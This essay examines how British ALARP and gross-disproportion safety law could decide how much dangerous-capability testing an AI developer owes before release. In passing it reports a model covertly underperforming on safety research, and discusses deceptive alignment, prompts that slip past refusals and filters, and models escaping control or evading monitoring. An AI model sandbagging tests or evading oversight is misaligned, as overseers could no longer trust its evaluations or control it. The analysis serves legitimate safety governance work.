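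Tests also lose much of their value if the model deliberately performs better or worse when it recognises that it is being tested, which a shutdown system cannot do. OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026) that one of its models had done worse work on some safety research without saying so. More tests of the same kind would not solve this problem, because the model might hold back in all of them. Testers would need a different method, such as further training to recover hidden abilities.

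AI tests also need a good oracle, meaning a reliable way to tell whether the model passed. Anyone can easily see whether a reactor has shut down, but only a specialist can judge whether a model's laboratory instructions would work, and sometimes only an experiment can settle it. If the graders wrongly decide that a workable method would fail, the developer will record a dangerous answer as safe.

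Nuclear companies also face some of these difficulties if they want to use AI in their plants. ONR's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026) still describes the technology's maturity as low and calls for more research by both industries.

### Arguing that a model isn't capable enough

An inability safety case is meant to avoid the need for such statistics. Buhl and colleagues sketched one for a model that anybody with a free online account could use. The objective was for the model to have less than a 1-in-10-million chance per year of causing an event that killed 1,000 people or more. The developer would consult experts to set "red lines", levels of ability below which the model could not cause such an event even if it tried. Capability tests and outside testers would provide evidence that the model had crossed none of them.

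No developer could establish that probability by watching the model in use, because reaching 95% confidence would take about 30 million years without such an event. The case instead relies on showing that the model clearly lacks a skill that every version of an attack requires, so the developer doesn't have to sample all the possible attacks. For example, a model that can't write a working program won't write effective malware, whatever the prompt.

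This is a good argument when the model falls far short of the red line. It gets weaker as models improve, because a modest elicitation gap could then hide that a model has crossed the line. Buhl and colleagues partly allowed for this in their sketch by including two buffers, one for a year of expected improvement in prompting and scaffolds and one for further training. The developer would have to prepare a new safety case once either was used up. But the developer has to forecast the size of the buffer, and one new method could use it up early. Buhl and colleagues expected that safety cases for much more capable models would have to rely on safeguards, or on evidence that the model would not use its abilities to cause harm.

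Feakins and colleagues argue that much of the work on AI safety cases starts too late, because the developer presents a model as safe on the grounds that it could not find any problems at the point of release. They accept that testing belongs in a safety case, but as one step in an argument that begins with the design, as it is when aerospace engineers test what happens when a bird hits an engine. In its draft principles, ONR takes a similar view of pressure vessels, which need a pressure test after manufacture and another after installation. ONR calls this an important test of strength, but warns against treating it as "a significant argument for the absence of defects".

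Feakins and colleagues propose that developers begin the safety case before training. The developer would first try to eliminate each hazard, for example by removing material about weapons from the training data. If it couldn't eliminate a hazard completely, it would reduce the risk through later training and safeguards, record the remaining risk, and name the person responsible for accepting it. Their worked example covers help with weapons of mass destruction and "deceptive alignment", in which a model appears to share its developer's aims while pursuing others. For each hazard, the developer would provide evidence from development, deployment and the period after release.

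Feakins and colleagues are right that a search that finds nothing is weak evidence by itself, especially when the searchers can't show how thorough they were. It is less clear how much evidence from earlier in a model's development would add. An aerospace engineer can calculate the load a wing will bear, but an AI developer can't yet calculate which abilities a model will lack after the developer filters its training data. Feakins and colleagues concede that training a model to refuse requests works imperfectly, and that mathematical proof will probably be difficult for systems this complex. Littlewood and Strigini found that combining a good development record with a long clean test increases confidence, though not dramatically. A safety case that covers the whole life of a model would still be better than one based on final tests, because it would be less likely to fail if one piece of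 evidence turned out to be wrong.

### Can testing stop once the case is made?

The paper by Bowen and colleagues that called on AI companies to report evaluations from before and after mitigation also criticised safety cases, but for allowing too little testing. According to Feakins and colleagues, the paper interpreted 1997 British Ministry of Defence standards as requiring evaluations only to confirm one compelling safety case, after which "testing can stop". An AI developer might then argue either that its model was harmless without safeguards or that its safeguards worked, and never test the other claim.

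Feakins and colleagues reply that this misunderstands what a safety case is, and that nobody in the field thinks safety evaluation ends on release. The Ministry has detailed guidance on managing equipment throughout its life, and its engineers keep re-evaluating their plans for possible problems until the equipment goes out of service.

That answer is convincing about how safety cases should work, but less so about how organisations always use them. Safety engineers have complained for years about "shelf-ware", safety cases that nobody consults after approval, and "paper safety", in which a firm writes the document to confirm a decision it has already made. Feakins and colleagues mention both problems. Their reply also leaves open how much testing a developer must do before release, and a promise to keep evaluating a model could become an excuse for releasing it early.

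### What else the ALARP argument needs

A developer that can't rule out a dangerous ability can assume that the model has it, much as several companies did when they added biological safeguards in 2025. The developer then has to ask which further protections would be grossly disproportionate, and it can answer this without first determining exactly what the model can do.

The safeguards need evidence too, and layering them raises the same problem as at Sizewell B. Suppose a model trained to refuse dangerous requests does so 99% of the time, and a separate AI filter blocks 99% of the dangerous answers that get through. If the two fail independently, only 1 request in 10,000 will succeed. But a prompt that disguises a request well enough to get past the model may well get past the filter too, and in the worst case 1 in 100 would still succeed. A different kind of barrier would be more valuable,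 such as checking who customers are before giving them access to advanced biology tools. These checks are the nearest thing an AI developer has to a simple hardware backup, though people can evade them too.

Monitoring can catch misuse that testers did not anticipate. In Buhl and colleagues' sketch, an AI assistant monitors how people use the model and reports suspected violations to a member of staff. ONR's rules on fault detection would be useful here. Under them, inspectors should reject any claim that a system detects 100% of faults, and a firm that takes credit for detection must specify how people will respond and how long repairs will take. By that standard, a developer should get little credit for an alert that staff read two days after the user received a dangerous answer.

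Staged release provides experience of real use, which laboratory tests lack. Suppose the first group of users has a million conversations with a model and nothing serious goes wrong. Under Littlewood and Strigini's assumption of no prior knowledge, the next million conversations have an even chance of being equally uneventful, but the next 100 million have only about a 1% chance. This assumption is pessimistic, because a developer knows something about its model beforehand, but the result is still a good reason to expand access in modest steps instead of going directly from a small trial to the whole public. Staged release works better for accidents than for deliberate misuse, because the trusted customers who get a model first are unlikely to include many people who would misuse it.

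Retesting deals with the improvements that attackers make after release. A developer could commit in advance to repeat its most important tests whenever researchers publish a substantially better elicitation method, or when it gives the model new tools. ONR takes a similar approach to long projects. It tries to agree on a fixed set of checks at the start, but if a new technique emerges that could significantly improve safety, the firm must consider whether adopting it is reasonably practicable.

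A developer that publishes its model's weights gives up most of these options, because it can't monitor or recall the copies and users can remove many of the safeguards. If testing before publication can't rule out a serious hazard, the developer should therefore treat keeping the weights private as a safety measure, which it could reject only by showing gross disproportion.

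## Does the test work when the harm could be catastrophic and its probability unknown?

Applying the gross disproportion test requires at least a rough estimate of the risk. For some of the harms that AI developers worry about, such as an engineered pandemic or the loss of human control over AI systems, nobody has one. Critics can then object that no amount of testing is ever grossly disproportionate to a vast possible loss, so the developer can never stop testing. They can also object that a developer who has to guess the probability can choose one low enough to end the duty.

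At £2 million per death averted and a disproportion factor of 10, a £20 million test is compulsory if it would avert at least one expected death. For a catastrophe that would kill all 8 billion people, that test need only lower the probability by 1 in 8 billion. A £20 billion test would have to lower it by 1 in 8 million. If the loss were infinite, perhaps because it included all future generations, any reduction would justify any cost, and the calculation couldn't show which of two tests to run first.

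But if the developer estimates that the £20 million test would lower the probability by only 1 in 10 billion, the test would avert 0.8 expected deaths, and the developer could skip it. If its estimate were 1 in a billion, it would have to pay up to £160 million for the test. No evidence could show which of these guesses is better.

The effect of an unknown probability depends largely on who bears the burden of proof. In Britain, section 40 requires the developer to prove that doing more was not reasonably practicable. A developer that can't support its probability estimate would struggle to do so, and the uncertainty therefore tends to prolong the duty. In an Australian prosecution, the uncertainty would tend to help the developer, because the prosecutor has to prove that doing more was reasonably practicable.

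### Does ALARP solve the problem of infinite severity?

Feakins and colleagues themselves raise the first objection, which is that if a release had even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, its severity would appear to be infinite. They think ALARP eases the problem, because whoever is responsible for the risk may decide that reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement, and release the model anyway.

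This mostly restates the problem. If the loss is infinite, any reduction in its probability is infinitely valuable, so no cost can be disproportionate to it. Feakins and colleagues allow the developer to stop but don't explain how to tell when.

ALARP helps in one respect, because it compares the cost of a measure with how much that measure would reduce the danger, not with the whole danger. The developer can therefore skip a test that couldn't affect any decision, however terrible the catastrophe, but the difficulty remains for every test that might affect one.

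A court might also disregard a very remote catastrophe, since Lord Hope excluded "trivial or fanciful" risks from the 1974 Act. HSE normally asks firms to consider only reasonably foreseeable events, so the owner of a sound building needn't plan for its collapse. But HSE makes an exception where the consequences would be extreme. The operator of a major chemical plant, for example, may have to consider a severe earthquake because it could set off an even greater disaster. An AI developer therefore couldn't dismiss a possible catastrophe just because it was remote.

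### How HSE handles uncertainty and multiple deaths

HSE addresses unknown probabilities most fully in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, which it still publishes as the approach its inspectors take. The document distinguishes uncertainty, where people know what might go wrong but not how likely or how bad it would be, from ignorance, where they haven't thought of what might go wrong. HSE's remedies for ignorance are to consult widely and work openly, so that outsiders can point out what the experts have missed.

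When HSE lacks the numbers to assess a risk, it makes cautious assumptions. If the likelihood is highly uncertain, it assumes that the event will happen and focuses on the consequences. If the consequences are uncertain too, it constructs a credible scenario, which could be anything from the most likely bad outcome to the worst possible one. For example, it may assume that a chemical suspected of causing cancer does cause it, and require very strict controls. There must be good reason to expect serious harm, such as a sound theoretical explanation or a close resemblance to something already known to be dangerous.

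HSE chooses protections by assuming that a catastrophe will happen, but this doesn't justify unlimited spending. The definition of the precautionary principle that HSE quotes, from a 1992 United Nations conference, calls for "cost effective measures". HSE also warns against "paralysis by analysis", in which people use the need for more information as an excuse to put off a decision. An AI developer following HSE's approach would add safeguards against a suspected ability instead of testing indefinitely.

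HSE does not treat an absence of evidence of risk as evidence that there is no risk, but it accepts that finding nothing after persistent and thorough efforts "may be indicative". Thorough elicitation that finds no dangerous capability can therefore provide some evidence against the risk.

HSE gives extra weight to the consequences of accidents that could kill many people at once, and considers a higher value per death appropriate where people are especially averse to a risk. HSE's *ALARP SPC 9* (2025) requires a firm to count the risk of multiple deaths but not the wider political repercussions, such as those that followed the Ladbroke Grove rail crash. An AI developer would therefore count the deaths from a pandemic but not the public backlash against AI. The extra weight makes more precautions compulsory, which is sensible for large accidents, but it also means a developer must do more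 testing before it can stop.

### Risks that no cost can excuse

The upper limit of tolerability doesn't depend on weighing costs against benefits. HSE acknowledges that this comparison doesn't by itself set a maximum risk, and believes that society finds some risks unacceptable because their consequences are too extreme, however unlikely. If a release exceeded such a limit, the developer couldn't justify going ahead by showing that it had already spent heavily on testing. It could stop testing, but it would have to withhold the model.

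This only works if people agree on the limit. HSE's limit of 1 in 5,000 a year for accidents that kill 50 or more people comes from a study of industrial sites at Canvey Island on the Thames, where ministers judged the risk just tolerable after improvements. HSE warns that the figure may not be valid even for a burst dam or a crowd crush. If a regulator still applied it to AI and lowered the permitted frequency in proportion to the number of deaths, the limit for an event that killed a million people would be 1 in 100 million a year, which no capability test could confirm.

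A limit can also be based on whether a hazard can be controlled, without setting a number. Regulations made in 1967 banned 2-naphthylamine, a potent carcinogen that vaporises easily, because exposure was so difficult to control. HSE considers a ban when it can't find a reasonable control that people could be confident would work, but stresses that such cases are rare. A similar rule for AI would depend on whether the safeguards would hold if the model had the suspected ability. That is hard to establish, but easier than estimating the yearly probability of a catastrophe.

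Someone also has to set the limit. Behrens and Özcan's *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* compares AI with nuclear energy, food, medicines and aviation. In those four industries, governments commonly define the acceptable risk and firms must show that they meet it, whereas AI developers mostly govern themselves. Governments can set different limits. The American limit for damage to a reactor core is 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, and the French limit is ten times stricter.

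### Risk thresholds for AI

In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British nonprofit, considered how such limits might work for AI. Unlike a dangerous-capability threshold, a risk threshold limits the likelihood and severity of harm directly. For example, a company might refuse to release a model that raised the chance of a billion-pound cyberattack by more than a tenth of a percentage point.

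A risk limit set in advance makes it harder for a company to persuade itself that whatever risk it has found is acceptable. It also helps the company spend its safety budget consistently across dangers. But Koessler and colleagues considered estimates of AI risk highly unreliable, and warned that a threshold could encourage companies to produce artificially low ones. They therefore recommended using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then basing decisions mainly on the capability thresholds. They thought regulators were ultimately the most legitimate bodies to decide how much risk is acceptable.

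The compromise still relies on a guess, because somebody has to estimate how much harm a given ability would cause. But the company would make that estimate before it had a finished model waiting for release, when it had less reason to choose a convenient figure.

Companies have adopted only part of this. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 of them promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable, but they could define these thresholds by capability instead of risk. Most of the thresholds they published describe capabilities, and the low scores that Stelling and colleagues gave for defining tolerable risk are consistent with this.

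Anthropic has since moved away from a fixed limit. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company's original policy specified the safeguards needed to keep catastrophic risk acceptable, and committed it to pausing development if it couldn't put them in place. Anthropic replaced the policy in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive's explanation that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

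The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes the thresholds in a set of recommendations for the whole industry, which the company doesn't promise to follow if others don't. For its own models, Anthropic promises to explain whether it thinks the benefits justify the risks. This is a weighing exercise, as in *Edwards*, but it counts the product's benefits and states no presumption in favour of safety.

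### Overconfidence and delay

Collman, Rogero and Brewer, three writers at MIRI expressing their own views, argue in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* that the frameworks of early 2025 were much too confident. They point out that even a disastrous bridge collapse won't kill a billion people, whereas AI developers don't know how bad their worst outcome could be. Yet the five frameworks they examined tended to treat a model's test results as its true abilities. To show this, they inserted the missing qualifiers into the companies' sentences, for example adding "we believe" to Anthropic's statement that a set of safeguards was appropriate for its current models.

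None of the five frameworks stated how much risk its company would accept after taking precautions, and none adequately allowed for tests that miss a dangerous ability. Anthropic had left highly persuasive AI out of its commitments because nobody understood that danger well enough. Collman and colleagues replied that an estimate showing the risk is small would justify leaving it out, but a lack of understanding doesn't.

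They want developers to publish numbers for the total risk, the reliability of their safeguards and the error rates of their tests, even if the numbers are guesses. This would partly answer the second objection to the gross disproportion test, because outsiders could challenge a published guess and a developer couldn't quietly change it to avoid an expensive test. The estimates would also exist before any accident, as Asquith required.

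Publishing the probability estimates wouldn't settle the underlying disagreement. Collman and colleagues think disaster is the most likely result if anyone builds superintelligence, while someone who puts the chance at one in a billion will get a completely different answer from the same formula. Some of Collman and colleagues' criticism is also out of date, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all since revised their frameworks.

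Prolonged testing may also do harm. A model that can break into a hospital's network can also help the hospital's staff find and repair the weaknesses before an attacker uses them. While the developer keeps testing, the staff go without that help, and attackers can still find the weaknesses by other means. HSE reports a similar criticism, that rules based on worst cases can overestimate risks and buy safety at disproportionate cost.

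Hackers threatened the hospital before the developer built its model, so delaying the model withholds help rather than transferring a risk. This counts against treating the harm from delay as a risk that testing transfers to other people, which would reduce the test's benefit in the legal calculation. Giving trusted defenders early access while testing continues is a more practical answer, because it would reduce the harm from delay and weaken the case for cutting the tests short.

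### Judging a model against its rivals

A developer might also argue that its safeguards achieve little if a rival offers the same dangerous help without any. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six companies' frameworks allowed for some such comparison. Under its framework, OpenAI could lower its safeguards only if it rigorously confirmed that the rival's model was dangerous and less protected, and judged that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It also had to announce the change and remain more protective than the rival. Meta's framework counted a model as critical only if the threat would not occur without that particular model.

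*Edwards* might seem to let a developer drop safeguards once a rival releases an equally capable model without them, because the test compares the cost of a measure with the risk it averts. Suppose safeguards cost £10 million and would avert £20 million of expected harm if there were no such rival. If 80% of the attackers they block would switch to the rival's model, the safeguards avert only £4 million of harm. They cost 2.5 times the harm they avert, so they are still compulsory at a disproportion factor of 3. If 90% would switch, the safeguards avert £2 million and cost five times that, so they are compulsory at a factor of 10 but not at 3.

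The developer would have to prove those percentages, and Williams and colleagues give good reasons to doubt them. Attackers may not know which model is the least protected, or may find it difficult to use. They may also achieve more with two models than with one. The argument is weaker still for accidents. If an unprotected chatbot harms some of its users' mental health, a second one will harm more people. If two models each had an independent 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one would escape is almost 2%.

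There is also a legal difficulty, because the duty concerns the risks from a firm's own business. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine a regulator letting an aviation company relax its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths. HSE gives the example of a railway operator whose higher fares might push passengers into cars, which are more dangerous. The operator doesn't have to consider this, because it can't control or predict how people will travel, though the government may consider it. An AI developer that warned of losing customers to a less careful rival would be making a similar argument. A British court might accept a rival's model as evidence that a safeguard would achieve little, but probably not as a general excuse for lower standards.

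Comparing its model with a rival's doesn't excuse a developer from testing. To show that the rival's model is equally dangerous, the developer would have to know what both models can do, which would require more elicitation.

Anthropic has replaced the clause that Williams and colleagues examined. If a comparison with rivals plays a major role in a decision to proceed, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must now approve the report explaining it. Anthropic also promises to delay development if it is clearly ahead with a highly capable model and can't make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.

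### Other ways to decide when to stop

A fixed testing budget would avoid the need to guess a probability. Anthropic's 2023 policy included a figure of 1% of a model's computing power for eliciting its abilities. Such a rule is easy to check, but the budget does not depend on how dangerous the model might be. A translation model and a model trained on virology papers would get the same amount of testing if they took the same computing power to train. Anthropic dropped the figure in October 2024 in favour of matching the efforts of likely attackers, explaining that specific methods may become outdated.

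A required margin lets a developer stop testing once its model is far enough below a dangerous-capability threshold that better elicitation wouldn't take it across. This suits weak models, but the margin has to be larger than the gain from better elicitation, which nobody knows in advance. When Turtayev and colleagues improved GPT-4o's set-up, its hacking score tripled, so a margin that allowed only for a doubling would have been too small. Anthropic's 2023 policy had a sixfold buffer, which the company dropped along with the 1% figure because the science wasn't mature enough to predict the right size. A margin also doesn't help once a model reaches the threshold.

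The third option is to apply safeguards by default. HSE expects a machine to have its guard in place even when someone uses it only briefly. Similarly, a regulator could require protections against biological and hacking misuse on every model above a certain level of general ability, unless the developer proved that the model didn't need them. Anthropic already promises to maintain or improve its protections against chemical and biological misuse.

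Under this rule, a developer could stop testing for a dangerous ability at any point, as long as it kept the safeguards. It couldn't remove them by guessing that harm was unlikely, so a developer that wanted to remove them would have a reason to pay for good tests. Some harmless models would have unnecessary safeguards, and some legitimate biologists would have their questions refused, though Anthropic's protections allow exemptions for trusted users. The developer would still have to test the safeguards themselves.

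Default safeguards work only against dangers that somebody has identified and knows how to control. They may not stop a model that can evade its monitoring, or one with a dangerous ability that nobody has thought of. In these cases, a developer has to choose between holding the model back and accepting a risk it can't measure.
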